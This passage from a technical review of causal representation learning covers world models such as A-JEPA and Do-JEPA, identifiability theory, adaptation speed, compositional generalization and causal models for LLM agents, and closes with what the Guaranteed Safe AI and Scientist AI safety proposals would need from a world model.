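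A-JEPA did well on simulated systems with five to ten variables. With five different actions, fewer than the theorem requires, the MCC was 0.857, and with fifty it was 0.959. Removing some of the observed quantities, so that the observations no longer determined the state, reduced the MCC from 0.958 to 0.531. The method was also sensitive to the balance between its two objectives. The MCC was low when the weight on prediction was below 0.50 and peaked at 0.948 near a weight of 0.51. The MCC can't be used to find that setting in a new system, because computing it requires knowing the true variables.

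The causal graph was harder to recover than the variables. The best score for its arrows was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect and both missed and false arrows lower the score. The recovered arrows were mostly correct, but a good share of the real ones were missing.

Liu and colleagues also compared A-JEPA with two recent JEPA world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, in four simulated control tasks with camera images, and A-JEPA had the highest MCC in all four. In one task, a decoder could predict the true state from PLDM's representation with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but PLDM's MCC was only 0.485, so its learned variables were blends of the true ones.

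They also trained the models on recordings of three types of robot and tested them, without further training, on two others. A-JEPA's predictions 20 steps ahead had an $R^2$ above 0.90 for both, while the other models' predictions became much worse. The test compared each model's predictions with its own encoding of the later images, so it measures how consistent a model is on a new robot, not whether its encoding captures the positions of the robot's joints.

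### Starting from a trained video generator

Retraining large models is expensive, so *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* keeps a trained video generator fixed. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. Running this process backwards turns each video frame into the model's internal representation, and a small additional network maps that representation to a few variables. The small network learns from time or from recorded controls, and the theory relies on earlier results for learning from such contexts.

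The tests used a simulated falling object, a simulated robot at work and a two-legged walking robot. The best versions of the method predicted the true state almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 1. Their MCC was between 0.63 and 0.70, so most of the variables remained blended. The older iVAE, using the same kind of data, performed about as well, with MCCs between 0.63 and 0.71.

For the falling object, the method recovered the graph of influences from one frame to the next without error. But the researchers first aligned the learned variables with the known true state and gave every method the number of causes of each variable. The result is therefore evidence that the representation contains the information needed to find the links, but weaker evidence that someone could find them in an unfamiliar system.

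A more direct test compared the model's predictions with the simulator's responses when the walking robot's speed commands were changed. For a command to walk backwards, the model predicted the right direction and general course of the response but underestimated its size. A model trained on the true state tracked the early part of the response more closely.

### Predicting effects without finding the variables

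*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) uses interventions to make a world model predict what an action changes. It does not claim to recover causal variables or graphs from pixels.

In ordinary recordings, other things change along with the action. If the lights usually dim when a robot pushes a block, a model can fit the data by attributing some of the change to the wrong cause. Resani and Shi save the complete state of a simulator and start two runs from it. The robot takes an action $a$ in the first run and a reference action $a_\varnothing$, such as doing nothing, in the second. Everything else is the same, including the random noise. The training target is the difference between the two later representations:

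$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}$$

If the lighting adds the same amount to both representations, it cancels in their difference. The objective is the squared error of the predicted difference, which stays the same if we rotate the representation. Training on this objective can therefore improve predictions of effects without separating position from colour.

Resani and Shi trained the control models on both runs as ordinary examples, without comparing them, to separate the effect of the comparison from that of the extra data. On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, fine-tuning LeWorldModel with the new objective reduced its error on effects by 28.4% relative to the control, measured in each model's own representation. When they converted the predictions into physical movements of the block, the reduction was 13.5% for models trained and tested on natural action sequences.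 In a test where actions mostly missed the block, the physical error was 3% higher than the control's in the cases where the block did move.

In another simulated task, where a robot finger pushes a block, models trained with this objective from the start had about 20% less error on effects when the block's mass and friction changed, but 51–53% more error in predicting the next state. Fine-tuning an existing model largely avoided this increase and reduced error on effects by about 13% under the same changes.

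The most informative results for recovering causes come from a synthetic system in which the variables were already separate. One model had to learn which variable an action affects first, using only a rule that an action should affect few variables. In every test it selected a variable unrelated to the action. When training also used information about which variables responded first in the paired runs, the model identified the right variable in 99.95% of cases. Ordinary prediction error did not distinguish models that had learned where an action enters from models that had not.

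The frame rate limited how much of the causal graph the model could recover. When four steps of a causal chain took place between two observations, the score for finding direct links dropped from 0.999 to 0.337, although the prediction error hardly changed. The model still captured that one variable influenced another, but not whether the influence was direct.

The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. Two trials with a real robot never start in exactly the same state, so the difference between them would include more than the effect of the action.

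### Classifiers and language models

Language models and image classifiers do not predict the next state of a scene, but a similar argument shows what their training determines. Most of them calculate the probability of a label or next word $y$, given an input $x$, from two lists of $d$ numbers:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a list of weights for each possible output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two models that assign identical probabilities. Dividing by the probability of a reference output $y_0$ removes the denominator, so that

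$$f(x)\cdot\big[g(y) - g(y_0)\big] = f'(x)\cdot\big[g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big]$$

for every input and output. If there are enough sufficiently different outputs, this gives one equation for each of the $d$ components of $f$, and the solution is $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some fixed matrix $A$. Two such models must therefore have the same representation up to a linear map, which may blend and stretch its components.

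This result compares one model with another, so it does not show that either represents the world correctly. Two identical models could share the same incoherent street map. The result also requires the two models to assign exactly equal probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that probabilities that are nearly equal, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, do not guarantee similar representations. Two language models with almost the same test performance may therefore represent text quite differently.

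A theorem that connects the representation to the world needs assumptions about how the data arose. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that the latent variables of each class cluster around a centre. Training a classifier with the standard cross-entropy objective then recovers the variables up to a linear map. For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that text depends on hidden discrete concepts. They show that a model trained to predict the next word approximately represents the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text, again up to a linear map.

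These results help explain why linear probes often work, but a linear map leaves even more ambiguity than a rotation. A probe that finds "hot" in a representation shows that the information is there, but not that changing the model's activity along the probe's direction leaves other concepts unchanged, as a causal variable would require.

### How prediction gets around the impossibility theorem

The theorem Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 concerns separate observations of independent variables, with no restriction on the mixing function. Each result above uses additional information, assumes a more restricted world, or both.

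| Training | Information beyond separate observations | Main assumption about the world | What theory says is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | Pairs of related observations | Independent normal variables that change at the same rate | Variables up to rotation |
| LeJEPA with *DSReg* | The same pairs | Also distinct footprints, and influences that do not cancel | Variables up to order and sign |
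| A-JEPA | Order of observations, and actions | No effects within a time step; actions change mechanisms in varied ways | Variables up to order and units |
| Fixed diffusion model with a small added network | Time or recorded controls | Mechanisms vary enough with these | Variables up to order and units |
| Classifier | Class labels | Each class clusters around a centre | Variables up to a linear map |
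| Language model | The next word | Text depends on discrete concepts | Log-probabilities of concepts, up to a linear map |

LeJEPA's case shows what the additional information does. The 2019 proof turned each variable into a normal one, rotated the result and then restored the original distributions. If the variables are already normal, only the rotation is left. Pairs of observations rule out nonlinear alternatives, such as one that flips the sign of large values, but they can't rule out the rotation, because $z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$ has the same form after both $z$ and $z'$ are rotated. Actions that change some mechanisms but not others break this symmetry.

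What predictive training recovers depends on the data and the objective. Predicting the next frame of a recording can be enough to recover a simple state, but not to separate its individual variables. To separate them, A-JEPA needs a record of varied actions, and *DSReg* needs a second objective that favours sparse dependences. For a kitchen robot, recovering the individual variables could depend on whether its data include times when it moved the cup for no reason.

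## Does a learned causal model make a system more reliable?

A learner that has found causal variables still has to put them to use. The case that learned causal models make a system more reliable has four premises:

1. When conditions change, only a few of the world's mechanisms change.
2. The learned model stores each mechanism separately, so most of it stays correct and a few new examples can repair the rest.
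3. The system uses the model to choose its actions.
4. The change affects only variables that the model contains.

If all four hold, a robot that moves to a new kitchen has little to relearn.

### How many mechanisms change at once

The first premise is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) rely on it in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, but admit that it is difficult to verify directly. They believe it mainly because an agent can rarely influence many causal variables at a time. This fits deliberate actions such as refilling a kettle, which directly changes only the water.

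The premise fits less well when the robot moves to a new place. A new kitchen may have a gas stove instead of an electric one, different lighting, and owners who leave things in different places. If the robot's camera is also at a different height, the mixing function changes, and the recovery theorems require it to stay the same. The number of changed mechanisms also depends on the choice of variables, as with the two laboratories' cholesterol drugs.

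If researchers know the variables, they could test whether only a few mechanisms change between two environments by fitting every mechanism in both and counting the ones that differ. Bengio and colleagues instead built this sparse change into their simulated data and studied its consequences.

### Speed of adaptation

If a model with the right causal structure adapts faster after a change, then how fast a model adapts is evidence about whether its structure is right. Bengio and colleagues tested this idea with two observed variables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N = 10$ possible values, where $A$ causes $B$. One model stores $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$, while the other stores $P(B)$ and $P(A \mid B)$. Both fit the original data equally well. The researchers then changed $P(A)$ and trained both models on a few new examples.

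The causal model has to relearn only $P(A)$, which takes $N-1 = 9$ numbers. Both parts of the reverse model are now wrong, so it has to relearn $N^2-1 = 99$ numbers. The two countries with weather stations show the same effect on a smaller scale. Between them, a model that predicts temperature from altitude has to relearn only the mean and spread of altitude, while a model that predicts altitude from temperature has to relearn all five of its numbers, including the slope, which changes from about −0.14 to −0.10 kilometres per degree.

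Over 10,000 simulated runs, the causal model typically predicted the new data better at first. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because either model can represent the new distribution once it has enough data. To turn this into a training signal, Bengio and colleagues let $p$ be the learner's probability that $A$ causes $B$, and minimize

$$\mathcal{R} = -\log\big[\,p\,L_{A\to B} + (1-p)\,L_{B\to A}\,\big]$$

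where each $L$ is the probability that a model gave to the new examples while it was adapting to them. If the $A \to B$ model gave them seven times the probability that its rival did, then raising $p$ lowers $\mathcal{R}$. The learner needs many short episodes of this kind, but nobody has to tell it what changed. In a first experiment with hidden variables, the correct encoder also gave a better value of this objective.

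Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found a gap in the explanation. Standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train such models, don't depend on how many numbers have to change. They depend on how far the numbers have to move. After $T$ new examples,

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \frac{\delta/\eta + \eta B^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

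where $\delta$ is the squared distance between the model's starting parameters and the best ones, $\eta$ sets the size of the learning steps, and $B$ limits the size of the gradients. The comparison between the two models therefore comes down to $\delta$.

When somebody changes the cause, the result supports the original idea. For variables with $K$ values, Le Priol and colleagues prove that $\delta$ is at least $K$ times larger for the reverse model. But suppose that somebody changes the effect, by cutting $B$ off from $A$ and giving it a new distribution. The causal model keeps a separate distribution of $B$ for each value of $A$, and has to move all $K$ of them to the same new place. The reverse model stores the distribution of $B$ once. It also has to remove the link to $A$ from its other tables, but if the new distribution of $B$ is far from the old one, making a large move $K$ times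 costs more. The exact difference is

$$\delta_{\text{causal}} - \delta_{\text{reverse}} = (K-1)\big(\|s^* - m\|^2 - R^2\big)$$

where $s^*$ describes the new distribution of $B$, and $m$ and $R$ depend on the original system. The reverse model starts closer to its goal whenever $s^*$ is further than $R$ from $m$.

In simulations with $K = 20$, Le Priol and colleagues first drew the original mechanisms uniformly from all possible distributions. The causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it was faster overall on an even mix of the two. When they instead drew mechanisms in which most outcomes are rare, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after changes to the effect.

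A learner that knew an intervention had cut $B$ off from $A$ could replace all $K$ tables with a single new one instead of adjusting them one step at a time. Knowing what kind of change has happened may therefore matter as much as having the right graph, and Le Priol and colleagues suggest inferring the intervention. All these speed comparisons use two variables that have already been measured. Only Bengio and colleagues went on to the harder step of finding the variables, in their first experiment with an encoder.

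### Unseen combinations

A simple test of the second premise is whether a network that has learned colour and shape as separate variables can handle a blue cup after seeing blue kettles and red cups. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found that separate variables helped with such new combinations much less than people had expected, though the networks were small and most of the images were simple.

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of variational autoencoder on images of shapes, leaving out some combinations of properties, and then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing images. The models could handle only the easier tests, however disentangled their representations were. The result was the same when the researchers skipped the encoder and gave the decoder the true variables. In a 2022 follow-up, *Lost in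 Latent Space*, Montero and colleagues found that when a model failed, its encoder had also put the unseen combination in the wrong place in the latent space. Models succeeded only if the training data left out few examples, or if the properties affected separate parts of the image.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison, training more than 2,000 models from 17 approaches. These included ordinary supervised networks, networks pretrained on large image collections, and methods that learn from pairs of related images. The images showed simple shapes, rendered rooms, real objects on a robotic finger, and artificially varied faces. The tests used new combinations of property values seen in training, values between those seen, or values outside that range, such as large objects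 after training on small and medium ones.

All the approaches struggled, and they did worse as the images became more realistic. When a property fell outside its training range, the networks tended to predict a value inside that range, so they might classify a large object as medium. Their predictions of the other properties stayed fairly accurate as long as only one was outside its range. This modularity would be useful in a reliable system, but it doesn't correct the prediction for the property that changed.

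Schott and colleagues also note that the recovery theorems' guarantees hold for the training distribution and may fail on a different one. If no kettle in the data was hotter than 80 degrees, the theorems don't constrain what the encoder returns for one at 100 degrees.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) later studied the half of the network that draws images, training it to draw a spot at given horizontal and vertical coordinates. Even when the two coordinates were separate inputs, standard networks mixed them in later layers and failed on unseen combinations. Changing the network or the training data so that each coordinate had its own pattern in the image largely fixed this.

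*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which success is certain. Its main condition is that the image is a sum of separate contributions, one for each object:

$$x = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 4 when the cup is on the left and the kettle is off, 6 when the cup is on the right and the kettle is off, and 7 when the cup is on the left and the kettle is on. If the two objects' effects on brightness add, the pixel must have brightness $6 + 7 - 4 = 9$ when the cup is on the right and the kettle is on, although no photograph shows that scene. The encoder doesn't handle such new scenes automatically, so it has to train on new combinations that the model generates. The sum is wrong when one object hides another or casts a shadow on it.

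Models that divide a scene into objects have also done better in practice. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that they can handle both new combinations of objects and new combinations of a single object's properties, though they still fail in some cases. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes mixed evidence more broadly, with some studies finding no necessary link between disentanglement and generalization and others finding a benefit in specific settings.

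### Unseen interventions

Predicting the effect of a new intervention is closer to what a robot or a drug developer needs. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) studies the case where each perturbation, such as a drug, shifts the average of the latent variables by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. If drug A moves the latent average by $(1, 0)$ and drug B moves it by $(0, 2)$, both together move it by $(1, 2)$. With sufficiently varied training data, a learner can predict the effects of new perturbations that are combinations of those in the data.

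For this purpose the learner needs to recover the variables only up to a linear map. Any linear map sends $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ to vectors that add up to its image of $(1,2)$, so the prediction for the measurements is the same. The learner can therefore extrapolate correctly without having separated any mechanisms. It can't predict the effect of a drug that acts in a direction no training drug did, or of two drugs that interfere with each other, for instance by competing for the same receptor.

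The second premise therefore needs correcting, because separate variables are neither sufficient nor always necessary for good predictions outside the training data. Both theorems rely mainly on a restriction on how things combine, and people have to judge whether that restriction holds for the system.

### Causal modules in world models

Recent systems add causal structure to networks that already predict well. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* adds its graph-learning module to eight ordinary world models. Training starts with the predictor, moves to the module, and then returns to the predictor. The tests cover four simulated domains: three bodies under gravity, a chemistry-like task, flat shapes, and cubes. For each test, the simulator changes one quantity, such as a body's position, and calculates the new outcome. The model has to pick that outcome from a list of candidates.

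In the gravity domain, the average share of correct picks rose from 12.4% to 23.7%, and the best model reached 41%. In the other three domains, the module raised the score in 14 of 24 pairings and lowered it in 10. Ordinary prediction several steps ahead was sometimes much worse with the module. One chemistry model picked the right state ten steps ahead 78% of the time without the module and 25% with it.

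Another test in the same paper makes it harder to credit the causal structure for the improvement. For one of the gravity models, the full training procedure raised the score from 11.5% to 31.0%, but the same procedure without the causal module still reached 27.7%, so about five sixths of the gain did not need the module. (The paper's main comparison gives 15.0% for the same model with the module, and doesn't explain the difference.) Training also used the simulator's true state to tie the learned variables to known quantities. Without that step, ordinary one-step accuracy fell from 91% to 9%, so the method depends on a list of variables known in advance.

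*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a preprint from the company Baize Tongjing Technology, uses a large pretrained video model, V-JEPA 2, without changing it. V-JEPA 2 predicts a representation of the next part of a video. A new network then works backwards from the present and the predicted future to a three-layer description: the objects in the scene, how each one moves, and how pairs of them interact.

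The company reports relative gains of 10.7%, 16.8% and 68.0% over V-JEPA 2. The score for predicting physical outcomes rose from 65.2 to 72.2, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 49.3% on questions about videos of colliding objects, and from 25.7% to 43.1% on naming actions in kitchen videos. The lead over the best baseline is smaller on the physical and kitchen tests, where VideoMAE v2, another video model, scored 67.6 and 36.0%.

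The new network trained on labels for objects, motion and interactions, which plain V-JEPA 2 did not have. The main comparison lacks a fair control, which would be a network of similar size trained on the same labels but without the three layers. Blanking out the object that a question was about reduced accuracy on the physical test from 71.8% to 63.3%, while blanking out an irrelevant object reduced it only to 70.9%. This is good evidence that the predictions use the right object, but it concerns the network's internal state. The study did not test whether the model predicts the effects of intervening on the scene. Despite its title, the study uses no theorem for recovering causal variables.

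### From a causal model to better actions

A good model helps only if the system acts on it. In *Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024), Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues connected a language model to a simulator learned by CRL. They trained BISCUIT, the method that learns from video of an agent's actions, on images paired with short descriptions of each action, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". They used a small set of labelled images to match the learned variables to named quantities, so that the simulator could output its predictions as text. The language model (LLaMA 3, with 8 billion parameters) proposes actions, the simulator predicts the results, and a search procedure picks a plan.

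In the baseline, LLaMA 3 did both jobs and predicted the results of its own actions. The tests used a simulated kitchen and a small grid world with cars and traffic lights.

| Test | Learned causal simulator | LLaMA 3 as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: predict the state after 8 actions | 76% | 0.5% |
| Grid world: reach a goal up to 8 steps away | 42% | 6% |
| Kitchen: predict the state after 4 actions | 63% | 11% |
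| Kitchen: reach a goal up to 4 steps away | 44% | 11% |

The gap is large, but it has more than one possible cause. The simulator in the grid world had trained on a million images of that world, while the baseline had a description of the rules and two examples. Without a comparison to an ordinary network trained on the same images, we can't tell how much the causal structure contributed. The tests also used the same conditions as training, so they don't measure how reliable the simulator is when conditions change. The baseline was better at predicting the result of picking up an object, getting 69% right against the simulator's 43%. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest this is because the simulator wrongly treated an object's three coordinates as independent.

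Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, compare different models for the same language-model agent, which works with several modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. Suppose that staff used to charge urgent orders early, and that the warehouse ships urgent orders first. In past records, fast shipping would follow early payment, but charging an ordinary order early won't speed it up. If the records don't include which orders were urgent, more records won't correct the mistake of treating early payment as the cause of fast shipping.

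Song and Cai's method, CausalCompose, looks for cases where an action in one module is repeatedly followed by a response in another, and builds a graph of these links. It uses the graph to check each action before the agent takes it. People supply the modules, so the method learns links between variables it is given. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and in two customer-service settings (τ-bench).

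| What the agent receives | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| A model of past sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The true causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

On the 134 household tasks, using the true causal graph led to one more completed task than using no world model. CausalCompose's lead is about two standard errors over the sequence model, but only about 1.3 over using no world model. Song and Cai describe results without confidence intervals as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

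How the agent received the information mattered more. In another test on customer-service tasks, pointing out the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph, and from 45% to 60% for agents with a learned one. An agent can therefore have a correct causal model and still ignore it when choosing an action.

Song and Cai also work out when errors in the learned mechanisms cancel the benefit of a causal model. In a linear system, let $b$ be the error that a hidden common cause produces in the sequence model's prediction for the module the agent acts on, and let $T_v$ be the total effect of module $v$ on the outcome. If the causal model has every true link, and the squared error of each mechanism is at most $\varepsilon$, it is sure to predict better when

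$$(T_k\, b)^2 \;>\; \varepsilon\,\Big(\sum_v |T_v|\Big)^2$$

where $k$ is the module the agent acts on. Take two modules, with $b = 1$ and an effect of 0.5 from the first on the second. The left side is 0.25 and the sum is 1.5, so the guarantee holds only while $\varepsilon$ stays below 0.11. Above that, a causal model with the right graph may predict worse than a model that has the wrong idea about causes.

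### Changes the model has no variable for

The fourth premise fails whenever the outcome depends on something that nobody thought of and the training data didn't reveal. Suppose a robot's model represents a kettle's lever and water, and gives a 95% probability of hot water when the lever is down. During a power cut the water stays cold, but the model has no variable for power, so it still gives 95%.

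A network that predicts from the whole camera image may do better, because it could have learned that kettles don't heat when the oven's clock is dark. A tidy causal model might leave out the clock because it has no effect on the kettle. Song and Cai's simulations show a milder form of this. When the recorded data contained more information about the hidden cause, the causal model's advantage over the sequence model shrank by about half, from 0.254 to 0.132 in mean squared error.

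A causal model at least makes definite predictions that the system can check. If the robot presses the lever on three separate occasions and gets cold water each time, the model's probability for that outcome was about $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. A robot that keeps track of such unlikely results can conclude that its model no longer applies, even if it can't tell why. CausalCompose does a simple version of this by comparing the result of each action with the prediction and passing the difference to the next decision. This catches errors only after the robot has acted, which is acceptable when the result is cold tea but not when the first mistake does serious harm.

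### Confident mistakes

A wrong causal model can also be worse than no causal model. Suppose again that the kettle's lever is either a switch or a gauge, and that past records fit both. A robot plans to make the kettle safe for a child by lifting the lever and waiting half an hour. The chance that the water is still hot after that is 2% if the lever is a switch, but 80% if it is a gauge, because lifting a gauge does nothing.

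A learner that has to return one graph may pick the switch as the cause, and the robot will then report a risk of 2%. A vaguer model that records only that the water is usually hot would have made the robot cautious. The structure that makes a causal model useful for planning also lets the robot draw precise conclusions from a guess.

CausalCompose could add false links because it keeps a link as soon as one trial confirms it. Its theorem shows only that it is unlikely to miss true links. If unrelated events passed its checks in 5% of trials, it would have a 64% chance of adding a false link within 20 trials. The checks for consistent timing and direction should lower that 5% rate, but the theorem sets no limit on it.

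The usual reply is to keep several causal models and weight them by how well they fit the evidence. Suppose the robot gives 95% to the switch and 5% to the gauge. The risk is then

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.059$$

or about 6%, three times what the single model gave. If the robot may act only below 5%, it has to find out more first. It can lift the lever once while nobody is near and check the water afterwards. If the water has gone cold, the weight on the switch rises to about 99% and the risk falls to under 3%.

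Such averaging works only if one of the models is close to the truth. If a hidden timer controls the kettle and the lever does nothing, the robot could become increasingly certain of whichever wrong model fits better. The number of candidates also grows very fast, from 25 graphs without loops for three variables to about $4 \times 10^{18}$ for ten, so a program can only sample them. In CRL the variables are uncertain as well as the graph, but most of the recovery methods return a single encoder and a single graph.

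### What two safety proposals need from a world model

Two proposals for safer AI give a world model a central role, and both ask more of it than accurate prediction.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof is only as reliable as the world model, so the paper ranks kinds of world model by how much assurance they give. The weakest are only implicit in the training data. Learned black-box simulators rank somewhat higher, and probabilistic causal models audited by human experts rank higher still. Near the top are models formally proved to be sound simplifications of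 physical law.

Learned causal models are meant to sit in the middle of this scale, but they don't yet. An expert can audit a variable only after someone has worked out what it stands for, and in the tests on rendered scenes most methods still returned blends of the underlying variables. A proof also needs a bound on the model's errors, but the recovery theorems mostly describe what unlimited data would determine. Even small known errors can grow over many steps. Song and Cai prove for linear systems that repeated effects of strength 0.9 can multiply a squared error by up to 100, and that above strength 1 the error can grow without limit. A verifier would therefore need to bound the strength of the loops in the world as well as the error in each mechanism.

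*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with a component that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system should keep many theories that fit the data rather than commit to the best one, for the same reason that the robot should not settle on the switch. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

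Both papers are research agendas, and neither presents a working world model broad enough to supervise a general-purpose agent. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, to pursue the first idea. Yoshua Bengio, who led the 2019 work on adaptation speed, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the second.

CRL could supply a guardrail with theories in a suitable form, since a causal graph shows what an action would change. The guardrail would also need a probability for each of many such theories, and "harm" would have to be one of the variables. Gkountouras and colleagues needed labelled images to connect learned variables to the positions of toy cars. Connecting them to harm would require labels that people agree on for situations, many of which have never happened.
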